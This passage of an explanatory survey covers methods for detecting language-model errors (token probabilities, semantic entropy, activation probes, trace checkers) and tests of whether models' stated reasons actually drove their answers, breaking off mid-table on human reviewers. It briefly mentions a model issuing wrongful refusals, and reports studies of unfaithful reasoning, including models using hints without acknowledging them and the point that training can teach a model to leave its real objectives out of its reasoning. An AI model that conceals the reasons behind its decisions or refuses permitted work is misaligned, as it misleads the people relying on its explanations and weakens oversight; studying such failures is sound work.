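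In science, mathematical derivations and many claims about computer programs can be formalised. Empirical conclusions can be too, but only with premises that logic can't test. To infer from exam results that an AI tutor raised marks, a solver would need the premise that the pupils who signed up were otherwise like those who did not. Writing that premise down lets a reader challenge it. But GPT-6 Astra's faulty conclusion about the unfinished runs would pass a formal check if the translation included the false premise behind it.

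In teaching, formal checks suit exercises in logic, algebra and proof. They are easiest when students already write in a formal notation, as in the logic proofs that Yasir and colleagues used, because nothing has to be translated. Proofs in ordinary English are riskier to mark because the translation has to preserve the student's mistakes, and a model that keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof will tend to repair them. A student who incorrectly wrote "x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²" could then be told that the proof was verified. To avoid this, the tool should translate each line as the student wrote it and let Lean reject the incorrect ones.

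## Detecting errors from a model's uncertainty and internal states

Checks of sources, steps and formal logic work on the finished text. A language model also produces numbers while it writes, and some detectors use these to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. These detectors can be used even when a claim has no citation and the argument can't be translated into formal logic.

### Three kinds of signal

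*Token probabilities* require the least computation to use. Suppose a model writes a four-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.15. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so most detectors instead use an average or look for the least likely token. In this example, the least likely token is the third, which might be the volume number in a citation.

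Other detectors generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and check whether they disagree. A model that has learned what a court decided should describe the decision similarly each time, while invented details tend to vary.

*Probes* use activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind computes

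P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each of them and b is a constant. Researchers collect answers that they have labelled right or wrong, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, works in this way.

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
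|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none |
| Repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | Several more runs of the model |
| Probes | The activations, and labelled answers for training | Little, once someone has trained the probe |

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, and they may not have access to token probabilities either. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 through its developer's online service, which didn't provide the token probabilities that three of the paper's detectors needed. The researchers were left with methods that compare repeated answers.

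### Semantic entropy

A low token probability doesn't always mean the model is uncertain about a fact. "Six years", "6 years" and "The limit is six years" all give the same answer, and a model may divide its probability among them. *Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar described it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it well known.

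The method first collects several answers to one question. A second model then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, the method measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

Start with the surprise of a single outcome. If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is −ln p. This is 0 for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. The surprises of independent outcomes also add up, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Entropy is the average surprise, with each meaning c weighted by its probability p_c:

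H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers. Using these shares as the probabilities,

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, because ln 1 is 0. (Some versions weight each meaning by the token probabilities of its answers instead of counting them.)

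The entropy is also 0 if all ten answers contain the same logical error. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave wrongful refusals under the spacecraft statute, and a detector would have ranked them among the answers least likely to be wrong.

Token probabilities sometimes help detect errors when all of a model's answers to a question have the same meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, on such questions, token uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones in six of seven datasets. Neither token uncertainty nor disagreement between answers reveals an error that the model repeats with high token probabilities.

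Which signal detects errors better depends on the task. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4o family. On one set of maths problems, token-probability methods had an AUROC (the chance that an error scores above a correct answer) of 0.82 to 0.84, while methods that compare answers had 0.78 to 0.80. On programming problems, semantic entropy reached 0.85, while the token-probability methods had 0.71 to 0.76.

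Most of these tests use short answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that in long answers, token probability and entropy alone did not reliably beat guessing at separating correct claims from incorrect ones. Legal memos and literature reviews are more like these long answers than like short quiz answers.

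### Confident errors

Detectors are worst at finding the errors that a model states with confidence, which are the ones readers most need help with. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted models' wrong answers into three groups and then re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They asked each question again in different words, with different instructions and with different amounts of randomness.

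If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, since the model apparently had the knowledge but did not use it consistently. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a confabulation. The third group contains questions the model never got right but expressed doubt about at least once, for example by answering "I don't know".

The detection methods flagged this third group more often than the confident errors, but a reader can notice "I'm not sure" without a detector. A test that counts all three groups as hallucinations therefore makes a detector look more useful than it is. Most research doesn't separate the groups. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 of 24 researchers agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four had done so in their own work.

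The sorting is imperfect because a model can guess the right answer. If each guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, ten rewordings will produce at least one right answer about 65% of the time. Some of the "illusions" may therefore be questions to which the model never had the answer.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that models fail to use what they know. Eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 questions without web access. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. A simple example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the possible answers. The models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of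 these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts one at a time.

A further 500 questions concerned everyday decisions. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking:

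1. The car wash is 50 metres away.
2. People should walk such a short distance.
3. Therefore this person should walk.

Line 2 is a good rule for most errands, but here the car also has to get to the car wash, which no model needs to look up.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to how often associations occur in the training data. Short distances appear with walking far more often than with car washes, so the model follows the more common association. They also prove a theorem to this effect, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidate answers. This nearly assumes the failure that the theorem is meant to explain, so the experiments are better evidence.

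Outside evidence helps with only some of these errors. GPT-5, for example, found many more of the citation errors that Liu and colleagues studied when it had search tools and court records. A model's confidence can't replace the lookup, because the model may be confident about a case that doesn't exist. But a source would not have corrected the car wash argument, because the mistake there was in how the model applied a general rule.

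### Test sets that give away the answer

Many papers on probes and similar detectors report an AUROC above 0.9. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that flaws in the test sets explain much of this success. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on two datasets with 11 other open models.

In four of the six datasets, the prompt includes both a correct answer and a false one. An invented example is "Question: When did the court decide *Anthony*? Correct: 2002. Hallucination: 2005." A model's activations depend on everything in the prompt, so a probe can learn to recognise the labels or the typical wording of false answers. It would then score well without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

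To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the wording of the false and correct answers, giving more weight to rare words. The table shows its AUROC beside those of SAPLMA, DRIFT (their own probe, which measures how activations change between layers) and SelfCheckGPT (which looks for contradictions among ten answers).

| Dataset | Answers in the prompt? | Text baseline | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
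|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The baseline needs the correct answer, so it can't be used as a detector in practice. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval also doesn't prove that DRIFT used the same clues. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model answered the HaluEval questions freely, without the two answers in the prompt.

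Supervised probes worked well on only one of the other two datasets. On HaluBench, which mixes questions from several fields, they scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, where answers should rely on supplied documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, about as good as guessing.

Their own results contradict this range. A method that measures how much activations vary across repeated answers scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39. Differences in wording may account for part of the probes' success on HaluBench too. The researchers describe the text baseline as no better than chance on datasets without answers in the prompt, but it scored 0.77 on HaluBench.

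The main criticism still holds because it is based on how the datasets were built and on the drop from 0.96 to 0.62. Anyone interpreting a vendor's AUROC needs to know whether the model wrote the test answers itself and whether its prompt contained the correct answer.

A probe also learns patterns specific to its training set. DRIFT had an AUROC of only 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth, where 0.5 is chance. A law firm therefore could not assume that a probe trained on general questions would work on its memos. Training a new probe may not take much data, since DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples.

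### One detector, many scores

SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX*, but between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the model, in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

The difference probably comes from who wrote the answers. In *OpenHalDet*, each model answered the questions itself and GPT-4o-mini labelled the results. *PARALLAX* used human experts' labels published before Llama 3.3 existed, so the probe was probably reading Llama's activations while Llama processed another model's answer. Those activations may contain little information about why that other model went wrong. *OpenHalDet*'s higher scores are also open to doubt, since GPT-4o-mini must have mislabelled some answers.

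*OpenHalDet* is the broadest comparison of these methods, with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. All the detectors judge the same set of answers, and Li and colleagues leave out answers in which the model abstained. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four:

| Detector | Signal | Short questions | Supplied documents | Summaries | Maths | Code |
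|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Probes have the highest scores in most columns, but access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, the eight methods that use activations averaged 0.66 across all tasks, the same as the methods that use only token probabilities or only text. No detector did well on summaries. On code, perplexity did better than either probe, and it takes almost no extra computation.

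Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on maths across the four models, far below the 0.78 to 0.80 it reached with a GPT-4o model on other maths problems. One likely reason is that the models in *OpenHalDet* wrote out their working, and a program that groups whole texts by meaning can separate two solutions that end in the same number. Li and colleagues also used only five answers per question.

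Most of the detectors in the table would miss many errors in practice. Suppose a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would then catch about 37% of the wrong answers, and one with 0.91 would catch about 73%.

Scores are even harder to compare when a detector has to mark the faulty words. Suppose a memo gives the wrong year for a case, an annotator marks "in 2005" as the error and the detector marks only "2005". The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. If only exact matches count, the detector gets 0. If each word counts separately, its precision is 100% and its recall 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. If a mark counts as correct whenever it falls inside the annotator's, the detector gets 1.

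In *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a single prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the test counted characters, words, names or sentences. Human annotators also disagree about where an error starts and ends. When Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks with the majority view of the others, the average F1 was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlapping characters. A detector that scores 0.60 on one test may therefore be better than one that scores 0.80 on another.

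### Detectors for reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives a detector more information than a short answer does. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, argue that checking the trace can catch logical errors that internal signals miss, because a model can be confident in an invalid step. They add that these checks miss false premises, because a perfectly coherent trace can start from one.

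They are right about false premises, at least for a checker that consults no source. The Farris argument would pass such a check, as it would a formal one. The evidence that internal signals miss logical errors is much weaker. It comes mainly from comparing HaloScope, which uses activations, with V-STaR, which checks traces, on two 7-billion-parameter models. On Qwen2.5-7B, HaloScope scored higher on factual questions (0.79 against 0.64) and V-STaR scored higher on maths (0.77 against 0.70).

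Other results don't show this pattern. SAPLMA, which also uses activations, scored 0.60 on both kinds of question in the same experiment. In *OpenHalDet*, HaloScope did better on maths than on short questions with all four models. Combining the two kinds of signal still seems sensible, and Song and colleagues' combined detector beat both HaloScope and V-STaR on both tasks.

RACE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Joint Evaluation*, compares a model's traces with its answers. In one of their examples, three of four answers to a question were "New York City", but the traces reached that answer by different routes, often through false claims. A detector that compared only the answers would have seen near-agreement. RACE first shortens each trace to its essential steps and then adds up four scores:

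- how strongly the steps of the main trace contradict the other traces
- how much the answers differ in meaning
- how poorly the main trace predicts the other answers
- how many of the names and things in the full trace are missing from the shortened one

A higher total means a greater risk that the answer is wrong. On questions that require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across six reasoning models, one to four points higher than the best competing method on each. But the test labels record only whether the final answer was right, so a correct answer with bad reasoning counts as correct. These AUROCs therefore don't measure how well RACE finds faulty steps.

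In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning at all. They made two versions of each trace, one with the final answer replaced by the correct one and one with the sentence announcing the answer deleted. The reasoning stayed the same, so a detector that relies on it should still separate the traces that originally led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones.

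RACE often failed this test. With Gemma 3 27B on object-tracking puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 with the correct answer inserted and 0.55 with the answer deleted. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 0.24 and 0.59. A score of 0.24 means RACE usually ranked bad traces as safer than good ones.

The test is less informative about methods that only compare answers. When every answer is the correct one, the answers don't differ, so these methods must score 0.50. They may still be good at detecting wrong answers, but it is inaccurate to describe them as checking the reasoning.

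Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a simple alternative, TRACT. It counts features of the text, such as how often self-directed questions appear, whether hedging words become more frequent and whether ten traces end up using the same vocabulary. On the two tasks above, it scored 0.77 and 0.74 however the researchers altered the answer. The scores stayed the same largely because TRACT removes the answer before counting. With Amazon's Nova Pro on the object puzzles, it scored only 0.45.

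TRACT detects reasoning that wanders, which is different from invalid reasoning. The duress argument, for example, is invalid but has only three short lines and no hedging. If a model wrote it the same way ten times, TRACT would have little to detect.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use a model's activations to try to find the first wrong step, which neither RACE nor TRACT identifies. They average the activations over each step, so that each step becomes a point and the whole solution becomes a path. They expect correct reasoning to move along this path in ordinary ways and the first error to appear as an unusual jump.

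One version of the detector did well, but it requires the correct steps to be identified in advance, so its results can only suggest that a signal exists. The version that could be used in practice had mixed results. On PRM800K, a set of maths solutions with a label on every step, it identified the first error 92.9% of the time. On ProcessBench, another set of maths solutions, it scored 34.4%, while a simple measure based on token probabilities scored 46.3%.

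The usable version also worked much better on the model it was trained on. When Alvarez and Baheri tested it on that model, its AUROC for judging individual steps was about 0.94. On other models, it was between 0.33 and 0.59.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a running score that covers the whole trace so far, because an early error can affect everything after it. Developers could use such a score to warn users before the model finishes writing.

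These detectors may also work on closed models, whose activations users cannot read. A user can run a closed model's text through an open model and probe the open model's activations. The PRM800K result suggests that this can work, because an OpenAI model wrote those solutions and the probe read the activations of open models. But when Alvarez and Baheri left PRM800K out of the training data, the detector identified the first error in only 9.7% of PRM800K solutions, and its AUROC fell to 0.51. A user would therefore need labelled examples of the closed model's work on the same kind of task.

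## Testing whether the stated reasons decided the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain its method. The model gave the right answer and described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had also used memorised patterns for sums of about that size. The explanation describes a correct way to add, so a reader can use it to check the answer, but it leaves out part of how the model reached that answer.

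Whether an argument is sound is therefore a separate question from whether it led the model to its answer. A model that overlooks line 3 of the spacecraft statute and writes that the Act exempts everyone over 60 is giving an unsound argument, but it may be faithfully stating the rule it used. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between measures of faithfulness and the correctness of the answer, so checking one can't replace checking the other.

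### When faithfulness matters

For a proof, only soundness matters. If every step follows from true premises, the theorem is true, whatever led the model to write those steps. The same goes for a brief that a lawyer will check, because the court will judge the written argument.

Faithfulness matters when people will act on the stated reasons. A student who reads that an essay lost marks for thin evidence will add evidence next time, which won't help if the model marked the essay down for non-native phrasing. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know what to contest. A participant in one of the workshops held for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

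A judge who asks a model for a draft opinion has a similar problem, because in a close case the model can write a respectable opinion for either side. A well-argued draft therefore doesn't show that the legally relevant facts determined which side the model took.

### Changing the reason and keeping the other facts

To test a stated reason, hold the other facts fixed, change the reason so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. Suppose a benefits office must refuse anyone with savings above £16,000. A model refuses an applicant who has £20,000 and gives the savings as its reason. A tester could run four versions of the application 20 times each (the results are invented):

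| Version | Correct decision | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuse | 19 |
| Same facts in different words | Refuse | 18 |
| Savings of £9,000 | Approve | 16 |
| Savings of £20,000, different home town | Refuse | 7 |

Lowering the savings prevented only three refusals, hardly more than rewording did. Changing the home town, which was irrelevant under the rules and absent from the model's answers, prevented 12. The savings were a good reason for refusal but did not decide the answer.

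The reworded version shows how much the answers vary even when the facts stay the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next, so one changed answer proves little. An unchanged answer can also be correct. If the applicant also failed a residence rule, lowering the savings should not lead to approval, and the tester would have to change both facts before expecting one.

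*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such tests with an AI agent that edits prompts and collects 30 answers to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a line of code picked a random number between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error, the agent renamed them "a" and "b", and the errors fell from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. Three tools that read the model's activations did not help other AI models predict the results of such edits, so running the experiment is currently the better method.

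In Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), small open models chose between candidates and said what a rejected one lacked, such as the date of a film director's death. To test whether that reason decided the choice, Rastogi added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length and asked again. In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but this result did not clearly recur with other models or with more candidates.

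About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the candidate's profile already contained the fact that was said to be missing. A reader can catch those without rerunning anything. An early version of Rastogi's scoring program recorded the candidate the model had just rejected as the one it chose in 17.1% of the answers where this could be checked. This mistake would have added two positive findings, so testers should read a sample of the answers themselves.

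### Hints that models did not mention

Early tests of faithfulness changed a detail of the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checked whether the models mentioned it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

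These rates depend heavily on the test. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions without hints. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered that the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, because the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw the reasoning for only one of the two questions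 could not tell that the model had switched arguments.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Different wording can also change which facts a model recalls, which may explain some of these pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful on this test but mostly unfaithful on the hint test, so a vendor that quotes one faithfulness score should say which test produced it.

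Recent studies find that stated reasons contain real information but are not fully reliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's reasoning changed when its answer did, but found no clear sign of this in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning traces in ordinary use, without planting anything.

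Earlier research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a model's stated reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. The reasoning given for a long calculation is therefore more likely to be trustworthy than the reasoning given for a yes-or-no verdict that the model could guess from the facts. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested individual steps by altering the activations behind them. It concludes that the usual tests, which edit only the text, overstate how faithful the stated reasoning is, though the more capable of its two models did better.

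Developers often assume that reasoning traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on reasoning traces based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the legal authority it names. They told seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to name the authority behind each verdict, then swapped that authority for another.

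In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model should find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, but not of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. If it finds a violation under both articles, its verdict did not depend on which one it was applying, even though it named each correctly.

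The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Cases | What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| US court decisions (CaseHOLD) | The name of the cited precedent | 0.0% to 21.7% |

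The lowest figures, which come from CaseHOLD, are the least worrying. In CaseHOLD, a model reads an excerpt and picks the matching legal holding from five options. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe". A lawyer who read the excerpt with the name blacked out would usually pick the same holding, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful.

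The human rights figures also need a benchmark other than 100%. The researchers chose 30 cases for each pair of articles, and half of them involved a violation of the first article. If none involved a violation of the second, a perfect model would change its verdict in only those 15 cases, or 50%, because "no violation" would be right both times in the other 15.

Only cases whose correct answers differ give a clean test, because a model that applies both articles correctly must change its verdict in every one. Sadhu and colleagues ran five models on such cases for Articles 8 and 3, and also reworded the original question without changing the article:

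| Model | Changed, original cases | Changed, correct answers differ | Changed, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33% | 48% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 52% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 53% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 21% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 43% | 17% |

For every model, swapping the article had more effect than rewording the question, so the article did matter. But in the clean cases, the models kept the same verdict after the swap about half the time or more.

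A model can also keep its verdict because it gets the law wrong. Suppose it applies each article but answers only 80% of questions correctly, with independent errors. It will change its verdict when both answers are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. Qwen3 8B was right on 89% of the original cases, so by this calculation it should have changed its verdict in about 80% of the clean ones, far more than its actual 48%. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 69%, which implies 57%, close to its actual 53%. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from different cases, but it suggests that Qwen's verdicts often did not depend on the article, while legal mistakes could explain most of Llama's unchanged verdicts.

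Samples of 30 cases are enough to show that verdicts often fail to change, but not to rank models. When the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 cases. Sadhu and colleagues compared six models in pairs on two of the datasets, and only one of the 30 differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. None of the seven models is a leading system of late 2026, so a court or agency would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

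### Human experts also rationalise

Human decision-makers may do no better. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, and varied the precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

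Later experiments support the finding about precedent more than the one about sympathy. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) again found no effect of precedent, among 299 judges in seven countries. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found at best weak evidence that the law affected how 61 federal judges decided a car accident case, and no evidence that sympathy did.

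Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the 2016 experiment with GPT-4o and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions while sympathy did not. On this test, the model relied more than the judges did on the kind of reasons that courts give. The experiment covered only one case and one old model. Posner is still doubtful about AI judges, and in a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said it was unclear whether the reasons they give motivate their decisions.

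Barez and colleagues accept that people rationalise but still want a higher standard for AI. They argue that lawyers and others can check a human expert's account against documents, and that training can teach a model to leave its real objectives out of its reasoning trace. They add that researchers may inspect a model's activations but may not scan a judge's brain at will.

The most important of these differences in practice is that we can question people. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) notes that people can generally ask a human decision-maker for an explanation, and that those who make high-stakes decisions often have to record their reasons at the time. But *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) describes such records as the exception, and Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons.

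On appeal, a higher court asks whether the judge's written reasons justify the result, and it can overturn the decision if they don't. It doesn't need to discover the judge's motives. This review also protects people from bad AI-drafted decisions, as long as a person is responsible for the decision and someone can contest it. Posner wants a person to decide close cases for this reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

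An agency can run the same case through a model again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, which it can't do with a judge. Asking the model why it made the decision can't replace this test, because its reply is just another generated explanation. Someone who lost a benefit could ask for the test on appeal. The agency would need to keep the full prompt and access to the same version of the model, since a developer can change a model without notice, as the spacecraft tests suggest.

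## What human reviewers catch and miss

The usual safeguard for AI-drafted work is to have a person read it before anyone relies on it. New York judges can now adopt a rule that requires lawyers to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings. But according to *From Process to Evidence*, studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how often lawyers catch the failures. The paper also describes a law firm where a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy already required independent verification.

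Most experiments on professionals reviewing AI output come from medicine. Other studies have tested lay readers, peer reviewers and tutors.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 adults in the US estimated how likely it was that an AI model's answers were correct. Each participant read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a GPT-4o model, most with an explanation. The questions were trivia or exam questions on subjects few participants knew well.

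With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing (0.5). The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a stated level of confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest).

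Participants did better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when a low-probability answer began "I am not sure". But knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader what the right one is, and participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning traces, unlike those models. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

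| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who saw the trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Participants who saw the explanation defending the answer did accept more right and wrong answers alike. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance, and the apparent advantage of showing both sides also needs a larger test.

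The trace still gave many participants false assurance. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### What professionals catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct it adequately, although 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design, and epocrates summarises the results.

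Peer reviewers did about as badly on papers written by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two older trials with planted errors. In one, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In the other, short training packages helped only modestly. So the experts who let invented references through at NeurIPS were not unusually careless.

| Reviewers | Errors in the text | Share found |
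|---|---|---|
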